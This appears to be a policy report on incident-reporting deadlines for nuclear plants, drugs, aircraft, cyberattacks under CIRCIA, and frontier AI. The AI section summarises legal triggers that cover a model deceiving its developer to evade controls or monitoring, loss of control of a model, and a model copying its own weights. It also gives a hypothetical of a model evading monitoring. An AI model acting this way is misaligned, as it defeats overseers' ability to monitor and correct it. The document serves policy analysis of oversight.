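On Wednesday at 4 p.m., the utility sends money to a negotiating firm, which pays the attackers at 11 a.m. on Thursday. The utility's 24 hours begin when the money first leaves its account, so it must report the payment by 4 p.m. on Thursday. Under the U.S. Code, it must give the date, the amount, the currency demanded and the payment instructions. The negotiating firm does not have to file its own report, but it must tell the utility about the utility's duty to report. Because the utility has already reported the attack, it reports the payment in a supplemental report, the Act's name for a follow-up report. If it had paid before filing anything, a single report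 could have covered both the attack and the payment.

Three weeks later, investigators discover that the attackers used a former contractor's account. The utility's first report lacked this information, so the utility must now send it "promptly", which CISA takes to mean without delay or as soon as possible. When investigators find that the attackers also copied customers' bank details, the utility must file again. It would not have to report a new telephone number for its press office, because a correction must materially change CISA's understanding of the incident.

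This duty continues until the utility tells CISA that the incident is over and its effects are fully resolved. Companies can also use a supplemental report to withdraw their report of an incident that turns out not to meet the definition, much as reactor operators retract their calls.

### How Congress chose 72 hours

In July 2021, two months after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, Senators Mark Warner, Marco Rubio and Susan Collins introduced a bill with a 24-hour reporting deadline. It also allowed fines of up to 0.5% of a company's annual revenue for each day of violation. The argument for 24 hours was that an intruder who has compromised a supplier can reach its customers within hours, and CISA can warn them only if it knows about the attack.

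Industry witnesses at a House hearing on 1 September 2021 wanted companies to have at least 72 hours to report an incident. They argued that staff need the first days to contain an attack, that early findings are often wrong, and that a short deadline would overwhelm CISA with reports of minor events. They also wanted the deadline to match existing 72-hour rules.

A bill from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats would have created a Cyber Incident Review Office. Representative Yvette Clarke's version, introduced in autumn 2021, barred CISA from requiring a report sooner than 72 hours after a company confirmed an incident. On 28 September, Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced a third bill, which set deadlines of 72 hours for incidents and 24 hours for ransom payments. Warner and Collins also backed those limits in November. Congress left the measure out of that year's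 defence bill, but the Senate passed it on 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), fear of cyberattacks linked to such conflicts had made the rule more urgent.

Seventy-two hours was a compromise between supporters of a 24-hour deadline, who had a good argument for speed, and industry, which had a good argument for allowing some time to investigate. Many companies also already knew the 72-hour figure, which was an advantage. Neither side appears to have measured how much damage a warning on the third day would come too late to prevent, or how much more accurate reports become between the first day and the third.

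The starting point also changed, which may matter more, because a longer deadline can bring in a report sooner if the count starts earlier. The House bill counted from confirmation that an incident had occurred, while the Act counts from reasonable belief that one has. The water utility's engineer found the ransom note on a Saturday, so the Act's deadline is Tuesday. If the utility's outside investigators had confirmed the attack that Thursday, a 72-hour limit counted from confirmation would have fallen on Sunday, and even a 24-hour limit would have fallen on Friday.

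The 24-hour limit for ransom payments is easier to justify. A company knows when it paid, so it needs no time to work out whether the reporting period has begun. Fast reporting may also help investigators recover the money before criminals move it out of reach. In June 2021, the Department of Justice seized about $2.3 million of the $4.4 million that Colonial Pipeline had paid a month earlier.

### What Congress left to CISA

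CISA cannot shorten the 72 hours even for the most serious incidents, so it cannot create an urgent tier like the NRC's one-hour reports. A water utility has the same deadline when attackers are raising the chemical dose in its drinking water as a company has when its billing system is locked. The utility would probably call for help much sooner, but this Act does not require it to.

The Act also does not provide for extensions. Some commenters asked for more time when a company is also dealing with a hurricane or a pandemic. Others asked that companies be allowed to leave fields blank when they don't know the answers, which the proposal largely allows.

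CISA has more discretion over the trigger. It can raise the threshold for a substantial incident but cannot lower it below the minimum in the Act. It can also explain when a reasonable belief normally arises. Many commenters wanted reasonable belief to mean a confirmed incident, but CISA refused because it considers belief a much lower threshold than confirmation. It argued that Congress would have specified confirmation if it had meant that. The history of the bills supports this reading, because the House bill did specify confirmation.

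Even careful summaries can be unclear about when the 72 hours start. A table by the R Street Institute (2022), a think tank, gives the deadline as 72 hours from discovery. For the water utility, discovery could mean 6 a.m., when the screen froze, or 10 a.m., when the engineer understood why. The difference here is only four hours, but it is larger when a company takes longer to understand what it has seen.

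The ban on shorter deadlines does not cover supplemental reports. The U.S. Code lets CISA set their timing if it balances the government's need for information against the company's need to investigate and respond. Commenters suggested deadlines ranging from 12 hours after a new discovery to a year after the incident. CISA proposed to keep the Act's word, "promptly", which would give companies no fixed deadline to plan around and make lateness hard for the agency to prove.

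Other agencies also keep their power to set shorter deadlines. Pipeline companies must already report cyber incidents to CISA within 24 hours under orders from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). CISA can therefore have to wait up to three days for one company's report but only one day for another's, depending on which law applies.

### CISA's case for a broad rule

Because the 72-hour deadline was already fixed, the proposal focused on who must report and what. CISA's two principles were that it needed enough reports from enough sectors to tell a coordinated campaign from isolated attacks, and that it needed them early enough to warn others.

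CISA proposed to cover most larger organisations in the 16 sectors. As National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains, companies that counted as small businesses in their industry would generally be exempt, but some would still have to report. CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 entities. It expected 210,525 reports from 2023 to 2033, so at least a third of the covered entities would file none in that time.

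The rule's estimated cost was $2.6 billion, or about $12,000 per expected report, with $1.4 billion falling on industry and $1.2 billion on the government. Industry's largest cost was learning about the rule, followed by preserving data after an incident and then reporting. The total therefore depends heavily on how many organisations the rule covers. Extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours would save a company little if it still had to learn about the rule.

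Many commenters warned that too many reports would hide the important ones. CISA replied that it was "less concerned about receiving too many reports" than about receiving too few, and that modern tools for handling large data sets would help. Software can sort reports faster than the FDA's staff could in the 1980s, but it can't supply missing facts, and the uninformative reports from drug trials suggest that the commenters' concern is justified.

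CISA also refused to limit the rule to new or sophisticated attacks, although Congress had told it to consider doing so. Old methods that still work also warrant a warning, and a company may not know within three days whether a method is new. For similar reasons, CISA rejected limiting the rule to "critical" systems. Companies would have had to decide in advance which of their systems were critical, and an attack on one considered minor can still stop a business from operating.

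### The objection that early reports distract and mislead

In the first days of an attack, the people who understand it best are also trying to stop it, so filling out a government form takes them away from restoring systems. Companies may also blame the wrong software flaw at first or miss half the affected computers, and a warning based on those mistakes could send other companies looking in the wrong place.

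CISA conceded both points but answered that companies could do some preliminary analysis before the 72 hours began, leave unknown facts for later and correct mistakes in supplemental reports. The U.S. Code also lets a law firm, insurer or incident response company file on the victim's behalf. A utility's lawyers could file the report, but they would still have to question the engineers.

This is a good answer if the first report stays short. Under the proposal, CISA could add required questions to its online form, and the Act exempts such changes from the usual federal review of paperwork. A longer form would also create more work later, because a company would have to file a supplemental report when it learned a required answer it did not have at first. Limiting the first report to the affected systems, the suspected method and a contact would address much of the objection without changing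 the deadline.

CISA has since sought more detail through its existing, mostly voluntary reporting system. MeriTalk reports that a new form, released on 9 November 2026, includes more questions about how an attack happened. The form uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so that analysts can compare reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CISA has not said whether it will use the form under CIRCIA.

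### Enforcement without an automatic fine

Congress did not adopt the daily fines in Warner's bill, and a truthful report filed late carries no set penalty. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it first asks for the information. After 72 hours without an adequate answer, it can issue a subpoena, and the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce it. The government may also bar a company from federal contracts, and lying in a report is a crime.

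Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, told senators in September 2021 that subpoenas were too slow and that they should consider fines. Her concern was reasonable, since CISA must first learn of an unreported attack from another source, and the subpoena process then adds at least three days, by which time a warning may have little value.

CISA notes that reports from companies that comply are exempt from public disclosure under freedom of information laws, and that the Act limits lawsuits based on them. Pilots who report to NASA receive similar protection, but a company that stays silent about a cyberattack risks less than a pilot who stays silent, at least until someone else reveals the attack.

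### Where the rule stands

The U.S. Code required CISA to issue a final rule within 18 months of publishing its proposal. CISA published the proposal on 4 April 2024 and missed the resulting deadline in early October 2025. SC Media links some of the later delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. CISA held town halls on the rule in June 2026 and aimed to finish it by September, but missed that target too.

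CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, almost a year after the legal deadline. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) describes this review as the last major step before publication. MeriTalk reported that the rule was still unpublished on 11 November, and National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027.

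The final text may differ from the proposal. Commenters asked for clearer definitions, a lighter burden and a better fit with other federal rules, and CISA said it was considering changes. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. The Act already lets a company skip a report to CISA if it sends substantially similar information to another agency within a similar time, but only if the two agencies have signed an agreement to share the reports. Without such agreements, a bank or pipeline company might have to describe the same attack to several agencies on different forms.

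### What older cyber clocks show

CIRCIA's reporting requirement is not yet in force, so it has no compliance record. Five older rules offer some evidence about compliance, but none provides a reliable rate of late reporting.

| Rule | Deadline and starting point | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | 72 hours from discovery | No regularly published rate of lateness |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days from the company's decision that an incident is material | Early over-reporting |
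| Pipelines | 24 hours from identification | No public compliance rate |
| Electricity grid | 1 hour from determination | No reportable incidents in 2016 |
| European data protection law (GDPR) | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | Unnecessary and incomplete reports; fines for late ones |

The defence rule has the same 72-hour deadline as CIRCIA, and many defence contractors will fall under both. In November 2022, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, found that the Defense Department's system for its own cyber incidents often held incomplete information. This shows that a receiving agency can have trouble keeping usable records even when it controls the organisations that report, though it does not show how contractors behave.

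Since December 2023, listed companies have had to tell investors about a material cyber incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. In January 2024, Microsoft used the new disclosure form to report an intrusion by Russian hackers, although it said it had not yet determined whether the effect was material. Other companies made similar disclosures. In May, Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of corporate disclosures, asked companies to use a different section of the form in such cases, so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

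These companies had reason to be cautious, because late disclosure can bring lawsuits from shareholders. CIRCIA's reports are confidential, so that pressure will be weaker. The SEC's deadline, like the one for aircraft manufacturers, starts only with the company's own decision, although the company must decide without unreasonable delay.

Another SEC rule does not let companies wait for that decision. Stock exchanges and certain other market operators must notify the SEC immediately of a suspected intrusion, unless they can immediately establish that its effect is minimal. In April 2021, Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, learned that someone might have exploited a flaw in its remote-access system. It spent four days assessing the intrusion and concluded that the effect was minimal. The SEC still imposed a $10 million penalty in 2024, because the company's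 exchanges should have reported first and assessed afterwards. Two commissioners objected that the penalty was too large for a minor event. CISA's phrase "hours, not days" leaves room for the same argument about how long an assessment may take.

Weeks after the Colonial attack, the TSA ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours. A year later it extended the limit to 24 hours. The change suggests that 12 hours was hard to work with, but there is no public data on the reports to show whether the longer limit improved them. The extension was also only a quarter of the 48-hour difference between the limits Congress debated, 24 and 72 hours.

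The electricity rule gives stronger evidence, which concerns the trigger for reporting. Grid operators had one hour to report after determining that a cyber incident had compromised or disrupted a task needed to keep the grid reliable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's standards, recorded no reportable incidents in 2016. That year, the Department of Energy recorded four actual or suspected cyberattacks through its separate reporting form, and a federal response team dealt with 59 incidents across the energy sector. The 59 include incidents at oil and gas companies, so they do not measure how many grid incidents went unreported, but they make it unlikely that attackers ignored the electricity industry.

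Operators could have met the one-hour deadline every time and still left attacks unreported, because the rule did not cover attacks that had not yet disrupted the grid. In 2018 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered a broader reporting requirement, and since 2021 grid operators have also had to report certain attempted intrusions by the end of the next day. CIRCIA covers more kinds of harm than the old grid rule, including attacks on business systems, but like that rule it does not cover failed attempts.

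The most direct evidence on a 72-hour deadline comes from Europe's GDPR, which requires organisations to notify a regulator of a personal data breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, and lets them supply the details in stages. In September 2018, four months after the rule took effect, Britain's data protection regulator said it was receiving about 500 calls a week about breaches. About a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to its staff, that their breach did not need reporting. The regulator also complained of incomplete reports, and of companies that counted the 72 hours as working hours. Some of this early confusion may have faded with practice, but CISA should still expect many unnecessary calls in the first months of its own rule.

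Late reports under the GDPR can lead to large fines. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. The Irish regulator fined Twitter €450,000 in a case about whose awareness of a breach starts the reporting deadline. Twitter's American parent company was investigating a software bug at the turn of 2019, but did not tell its Irish subsidiary's data protection officer until 7 January. The subsidiary reported the breach the next day. The regulator held that the subsidiary should have been aware by 3 January, because a company cannot extend its deadline through poor internal communication. CISA's view that technical staff can form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred would prevent some of this delay.

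These fines show that some companies report late, but not how many. They also encourage European companies to report doubtful cases. CIRCIA sets no fine for failing to report, so American companies will lack that incentive. Over-reporting in Europe is therefore weak evidence that CISA will have the same problem for long, and missing reports may be the greater danger under CIRCIA.

The FBI has a rare measurement of how many victims do not report attacks when reporting is voluntary. From July 2022, its agents had secret access to the network of Hive, a ransomware group, and could see whom it had attacked. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of the victims had reported to law enforcement. The figure covers one group, and many of its victims would fall outside CIRCIA. But after the rule takes effect, investigators could repeat the comparison by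 checking victim lists seized from attackers against the reports filed with CISA. That would measure how completely companies report without relying on them to disclose the incidents they had left out.

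## What set the deadlines and what compliance figures measure

A reactor operator has eight hours to report that a plant's only high-pressure pump will not start, while a drug company has 15 days to report an unexpected death. Severity therefore can't explain why one industry has hours and another has weeks, although it often explains why some events have shorter deadlines than others within one regime.

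Regulators might base a reporting deadline on how soon they can act on a report or how soon the firm can learn the facts. They might also bargain over it with interested parties or copy it from an earlier law. If deadlines depend on how soon regulators can act, they should be shortest where officials would respond the same day. If they depend on how soon firms can learn the facts, events that take equally long to understand should have similar deadlines in every industry. A deadline set by bargaining should fall between the parties' demands, and a copied one should match an older rule.

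| Regime | How soon the authority can act | How soon the firm can know | Bargaining or copying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Explains the order of the tiers (NRC's own account) | Gives a second reason for eight hours, the length of a shift | A state asked for the four-hour tier and got part of it back | Mainly the authority's need to act; exact hours unexplained |
| Drugs | Explains why serious, unexpected cases come first, but not 15 days | FDA's own account, which it gave for two different lengths | FDA took 15 calendar days from an international guideline on trials | Mainly copying |
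| Aviation | Explains immediate notice of accidents, because evidence disappears | Explains the move from 72 to 96 hours (FAA's own account) | Airlines fought mainly over the triggers and the starting point | Differs by deadline; manufacturers' 24 hours unexplained |
| Critical infrastructure | Supporters of 24 hours relied on this and lost | Industry relied on this in asking for at least 72 hours | 72 hours met industry's demand and matched existing rules | Bargaining and copying, except for ransom payments |

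The conclusion about nuclear deadlines relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) stated reasons, and the agency does not appear to have published a record of how quickly it had acted on past reports. In 1999, one commenter suggested requiring eight-hour calls only for events that would lead the NRC to activate its emergency response organisation. The NRC replied that this was not feasible, because it sometimes activates the organisation for events that seem to belong in a lower category when the plant reports them. The tiers therefore reflect what the agency might have to do about a whole class of events.

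The eight-hour limit also had a different justification. NRC's *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors* (2000) records that Commissioner Diaz voted against restoring the four-hour tier. He wanted operators to have a full shift to evaluate a non-emergency event and report it accurately, and he noted that states could make their own arrangements with plants. The other four commissioners kept the tier. A regulator might choose eight hours because the agency may act within a day or because the operator needs a shift to work out what happened, so the reason can't be inferred from the number alone.

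The agencies' explanations of their deadlines are weaker for drugs and aircraft. The FDA said that 15 working days gave companies enough time to gather the facts, then said the same of 15 calendar days, which is about six days shorter. The FAA justified 96 hours by predicting that airlines would file fewer incomplete reports. The evidence is best for CIRCIA because the competing bills are public, so readers don't have to rely on CISA's explanation of them.

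Cyber incidents allow a more direct test of whether the firm's knowledge decides the length of a deadline, because several regulators have set deadlines for much the same event. Grid operators had one hour to report, pipeline companies have 24, and companies under CIRCIA will have 72. Different starting points explain some of this spread, since the grid operators' hour began only after they had determined that an incident was reportable. But the NRC also drafted a rule giving its licensees four hours to report a cyberattack that "could have caused an adverse impact" on safety or security functions, and those four hours would have started at discovery, according to Inside Government Contracts' *NRC Draft Cybersecurity Breach Rules* (2014). Engineers at a nuclear plant are unlikely to understand an intrusion 18 times faster than engineers at a water utility, so the firm's knowledge probably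 doesn't fully explain the gap between four hours and 72.

The NRC may need to act sooner than CISA does. It may also have reused familiar time limits, since the draft had an eight-hour tier as well. The agency had considered extending its limits before, when the commissioners told staff after the 2000 rule to consider similar changes to the rules on spent fuel storage and physical security (NRC 2003).

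A company that must follow several rules will make fewer mistakes if they share a deadline, which is a practical reason to copy one from an existing rule. But copying a deadline doesn't show that it suits the events the new rule covers.

Across the four regimes, the purpose of a report explains fairly well whether its deadline is set in hours, days or weeks, but explains the exact number much less well. Eight hours is a working shift, and 24, 72 and 96 hours are whole numbers of days. Regulators probably chose convenient numbers from a range that would have worked about equally well.

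### Why the compliance figures cannot be ranked

Drug companies filed about 90% of their expedited reports on time between 2004 and 2014. This figure covers only the reports they filed, so companies could have left half of all reportable cases unreported and still scored 90%. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft get reported. That figure measures completeness, and it counts a strike as reported however late the report arrived.

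Rates of late reporting can also be hard to compare across industries. The known rate was 9.94% for drugs and 13.5% for devices, but device manufacturers normally have 30 days to report and drug companies 15, so a report filed on day 20 would be late only if it concerned a drug. Many device reports also lacked usable dates. Aircraft manufacturers could have a lower rate than either industry without reporting any faster, because their 24-hour deadline starts counting only when they decide that a defect is reportable.

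For nuclear plants, the public record consists mainly of violations found by Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors. If the NRC doubled its inspections, it would probably record more late and missing reports even if operators behaved as before. The recorded severity of these violations also depends on policy. In 1999 the NRC proposed to place failure to make a required telephone call at the second-lowest of its four severity levels. Utilities called this too harsh in most cases, and the NRC answered that the level would depend on how much the missed call had impaired its oversight.

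The number of reports is also a poor measure of compliance. The NRC's averages, based on data from 2000 to 2022, add up to about 3.6 non-emergency notifications per reactor per year, including those that operators later retracted. A fall in that number could mean that plants had become safer or that operators had become less willing to report.

To rank the regimes, researchers would need an independent estimate of the number of reportable events in each industry, dates that the firms had not supplied, and a common rule for when the time limit starts.

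### An example with 1,000 events

Suppose an industry has 1,000 reportable events in a year. Firms recognise 60% of them as reportable. They report 90% of the recognised events on time and the rest late:

**1,000 × 60% × 90% = 540 reports on time**

Another 60 reports arrive late, and the authority never hears about the remaining 400 events. Timeliness is 90% and completeness is 60%.

Suppose the authority then introduces fines that raise timeliness to 100%. It now receives 600 reports on time, a gain of 60. If better monitoring instead raises recognition to 80% and timeliness stays at 90%, firms file 800 reports, 720 of them on time, a gain of 180. Raising recognition to about 67% would be enough to match the gain from perfect timeliness.

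The fines also add less to what the authority knows. It would have received those 60 reports eventually, whereas the monitoring produces reports of 200 events it would never have heard about, 180 of them on time and 20 late.

An authority that published only its timeliness figure would miss this. The figure would rise from 90% to 100% after the smaller improvement but stay at 90% after the larger one. It could also rise because firms had become less honest. If every firm that missed the deadline chose not to report, the 60 late reports would disappear and timeliness would reach 100%, but the authority would know about 540 events instead of 600.

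The example treats all events as equally important, but they are not. If the 400 unrecognised events are minor and the 60 late reports include most of the deaths, the authority should deal with the late reports first. The priority also depends on how easy the events are to recognise. Reactor operators recognise nearly every reactor trip, so the authority can gain little there except faster reports. For design defects, drug reactions and network intrusions, improving recognition would probably help more than speeding up reports.

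### The costs of too little time and too much

A firm with a very short deadline must often report on suspicion. Some of its reports will be false alarms, which it must then spend time retracting. The authority's staff must read every report, and may overlook an important one or stop reading carefully.

NRC's *Immediate Notification Requirement for Operating Nuclear Power Reactors* acknowledged in 1983 that the agency had some of this trouble with its original one-hour rule. But the agency clarified its vague criteria and relaxed some of the deadlines at the same time, so one can't tell from its experience how much of the trouble came from the one-hour limit.

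In 1999, utilities warned that reports of accidental safety-system starts would unduly alarm the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that these events had been reportable since 1983, that it had seen no such alarm, and that the utilities had offered no example.

If a deadline is too long, the authority loses chances to act. Before a report arrives, a hospital may treat more patients with a faulty device, or an attacker may get into more companies. The NRC kept requiring a call within eight hours for valid trips of a reactor that is not critical, because it wanted staff to look at them the same day and a written report might take 60 days.

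These missed chances are hard to count because nobody lists the warnings that would have helped if the authority had known in time, while useless calls are recorded in a database. This may lead regulators to favour longer deadlines, since they see the problems with short ones every day. Most changes in these regimes lengthened the time allowed. The NRC relaxed several one-hour and four-hour limits, the FAA moved from 72 hours to 96, and the TSA moved from 12 hours to 24. The FDA shortened its limit for marketed drugs, but mainly to match an international standard. The longer limits may still have been right, since the agencies had real complaints about incomplete reports.

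In principle, a regulator should set the deadline at the point where the harm from delaying action further would outweigh the benefit of better facts. That point comes early for an attack spreading through a software supplier's customers, and later for a single case of liver failure, because a few more days may bring a biopsy result and the FDA will probably wait for similar cases anyway.

### A short notice followed by a full report

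An initial notification followed by a fuller report avoids much of this conflict, because the firm can send the notification before it knows the cause. This works best when the notification takes little work. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* (2000) estimated 1.5 hours for a telephone notification and 50 hours for a written report. The agency expected its changes that year to save the industry 13,770 hours annually, nearly all from 270 fewer written reports. Making 180 fewer calls would save only 270 hours.

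Suppose operators find 100 conditions that might be reportable, and later analysis shows that 30 were not. If the operators phone in all 100 immediately, the 30 needless calls waste 45 hours, plus a little time for retractions. If they had to send full written reports immediately instead, the 30 needless reports would waste 1,500 hours. Operators could avoid this waste by waiting until they were sure, but the NRC would then learn late about the 70 reportable conditions.

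Making reports easier to file may also give companies less reason to avoid reportable events in harmful ways. One commenter told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that having to report accidental starts of safety systems gave plants an incentive to disable those systems during maintenance. The agency replied that its new rule letting plants report by telephone within 60 days, instead of in writing, would weaken any such incentive. Neither the commenter nor the agency gave evidence that a plant had disabled safety systems for this reason.

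A brief notice is less useful to other firms. When the NRC asked the industry about its notification calls, several commenters said the notices contained too little information to guide corrective action. According to NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), they learned mainly from the written reports, inspection reports, the agency's general communications and a database run by the industry's safety institute. These commenters wanted fewer calls, so they had a reason to play down the calls' value, but their point is plausible. Officials who hear that a pump failed to start can call the plant to ask questions, but engineers elsewhere need to know why it failed before they can check their own pumps.

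The second report therefore also needs a deadline, or at least someone at the authority who will ask for it. Otherwise a firm can meet the first report's short deadline with a few vague sentences and never tell anyone else what caused the incident.

### What happens when a deadline changes

Very little research measures the effect of changing a deadline for reporting incidents. There appears to be no published before-and-after study for nuclear plants, drugs, aircraft or cyberattacks, although regulators have changed deadlines in all four fields. The main study of late drug reports used data that began in 2004, six years after the FDA's current limit took effect, so it can't compare reporting before and after that change.

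Agencies have instead produced forecasts. In 2024 the NRC considered giving plants more time for non-emergency reports. It estimated that the change would cost $139,000 for new procedures and $87,000 for training across 54 sites, a total of about $4,200 per site. It expected marginal savings from fewer retractions but did not quantify them. The forecast doesn't cover how much more accurate the later reports would be or how often the delay would matter.

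Research on company accounts comes closer to testing the effect of a deadline, because governments have changed filing deadlines and researchers can compare accounts from before and after. When Britain cut the deadline for private companies by one month, the average and median filing times both fell significantly. Companies that seemed to be writing for outside investors filed sooner than the others and were much less likely to be late. The gap in filing times between the two groups stayed about the same after the change, so the shorter deadline apparently made both groups file sooner without replacing the incentive that investors provided.

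American evidence suggests that shorter deadlines can reduce the quality of reports. The SEC has brought forward the deadlines for larger listed companies' annual reports, and some researchers found that the quality of financial statements suffered. Research on foreign companies listed in the United States, whose deadline fell from six months to four, raised the same concern, but it also found that larger firms benefited and small ones faced no added burden.

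In 2004, the SEC also lengthened the list of sudden events that companies must disclose and cut the deadline for most of them to four business days. Share prices then reflected new information more efficiently, especially at companies whose disclosures increased most. Because the SEC made both changes at once, the improvement may have come more from the additional reports than from faster reporting.

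Annual accounts also differ from incidents because every company knows when its financial year ends, so it doesn't have to detect anything or work out whether a report is due. The accounting studies are therefore evidence only about how long firms take to prepare and send a report, not about whether a shorter deadline would make them recognise more or fewer incidents. A regulator could test that by changing the deadline for some firms before others, then comparing how many events each group reported, how soon, and how many reports it later retracted or corrected.

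## The reporting deadlines now written for frontier AI

California law already gives frontier AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from 1 January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours. The European Union has a voluntary scheme with four tiers, and two bills in Congress would set federal deadlines. Most of these time limits also appear in older industries' rules, but the events that trigger them are new.

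| Measure | Deadline | Trigger and start of the count | Recipient | Must harm have occurred? | Does a dangerous capability count without an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, unless the model deceived its developer | No |
| | 24 hours | Discovery that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | Same | No |
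| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident has occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Same | No |
| | 24 hours | Same as California | Same as California | Same | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days | Awareness of a serious incident involving a high-risk system | National authority | Yes, or a breach of fundamental rights | No |
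| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Awareness that the developer's model was involved in a serious incident | EU AI Office | Same, except for security breaches | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | Department of Commerce | For one trigger of four | No |
| | 24 hours | Discovery of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Law enforcement | Same | No |
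| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Knowledge or reasonable belief that reportable activity has occurred | Department of Commerce | No | Yes |
| | Shorter, not yet specified | Imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | Department of Commerce | No | Yes |

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have begun to. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same threshold. The two laws also define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of four events:

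- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

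A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The deception trigger doesn't apply to tests designed to provoke deception.

Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone has been hurt or any property damaged. If a criminal group copies a model's weights, neither state requires a report until the theft leads to death or injury. The 24-hour deadline has the same limit, because it applies only when an event that already meets the definition of a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk to life. If a developer learned that thieves were about to use its stolen model in an attack, it would normally call the police, but these laws wouldn't require it to.

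The deception trigger requires the developer to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Boeing made a similar judgement about its missing cockpit alert and concluded that it had nothing to report.

SB 53's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, starts the 15-day reporting period when the developer discovers the incident. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, is less precise. Its opening summary counts the 15 days from the incident, while its detailed list counts them from discovery.

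New York's rule for when the clock starts is more demanding, but it is unclear in a different way. The codified text, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), gives developers 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred "or" from learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. Suppose engineers have enough evidence by noon on a Wednesday that a model has been evading its monitoring, but the company's safety committee doesn't confirm this until noon the following Monday. The report is due on Saturday if the 72 hours run from the evidence, but not until the next Thursday if they run from the committee's decision. The Act doesn't specify which date governs, but the earlier one makes more sense, because otherwise a developer could avoid the reasonable-belief test by deciding slowly.

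The first report can be brief in both states. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later "may" amend the report, whereas drug companies and reactor operators must send new information. An AI developer could therefore lawfully file a few sentences and never explain the cause. Each state's office must review the reports but has no deadline for reviewing them or warning anyone.

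Both states also require periodic reports, as drug regulation does. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The state may therefore learn of a dangerous capability even if no incident has occurred, but perhaps months after the developer found it.

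New York is still preparing to receive reports. The state opened its online portal on 10 November 2026 so that large developers could register before the Act takes effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

### Which European duties apply now

The EU AI Act has one reporting rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the national authority about a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The two-day limit also applies to certain widespread breaches of the law. Whichever limit applies, the provider must report sooner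 if it has already established a likely link between its system and the harm.

Article 73 has had little practical effect so far. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" already have a binding duty under Article 55. Since August 2025 they have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this. Article 55 contains no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, supplies four:

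- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model's copying of its own weights to another place
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, while Meta declined. A developer that hasn't signed must still report without undue delay, but it can argue about what "undue delay" means.

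Infrastructure failures have a shorter reporting deadline than deaths, so the deadlines probably don't depend on severity alone. The authority may need to act sooner on infrastructure failures because they can spread, for example from one power network to others.

Under the Code, the deadline for the first report runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If a company builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model and a patient dies, weeks may pass before the model's developer hears of it. The Code also sets deadlines for later reports, which the American measures don't. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

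The EU's incident-reporting deadlines do not apply to a dangerous capability that has not led to an incident. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model meets the AI Act's test for systemic risk. That test is usually based on the amount of computation used in training, so officials learn from the notice that a powerful model exists, but much less about what it can do.

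### Two bills in Congress

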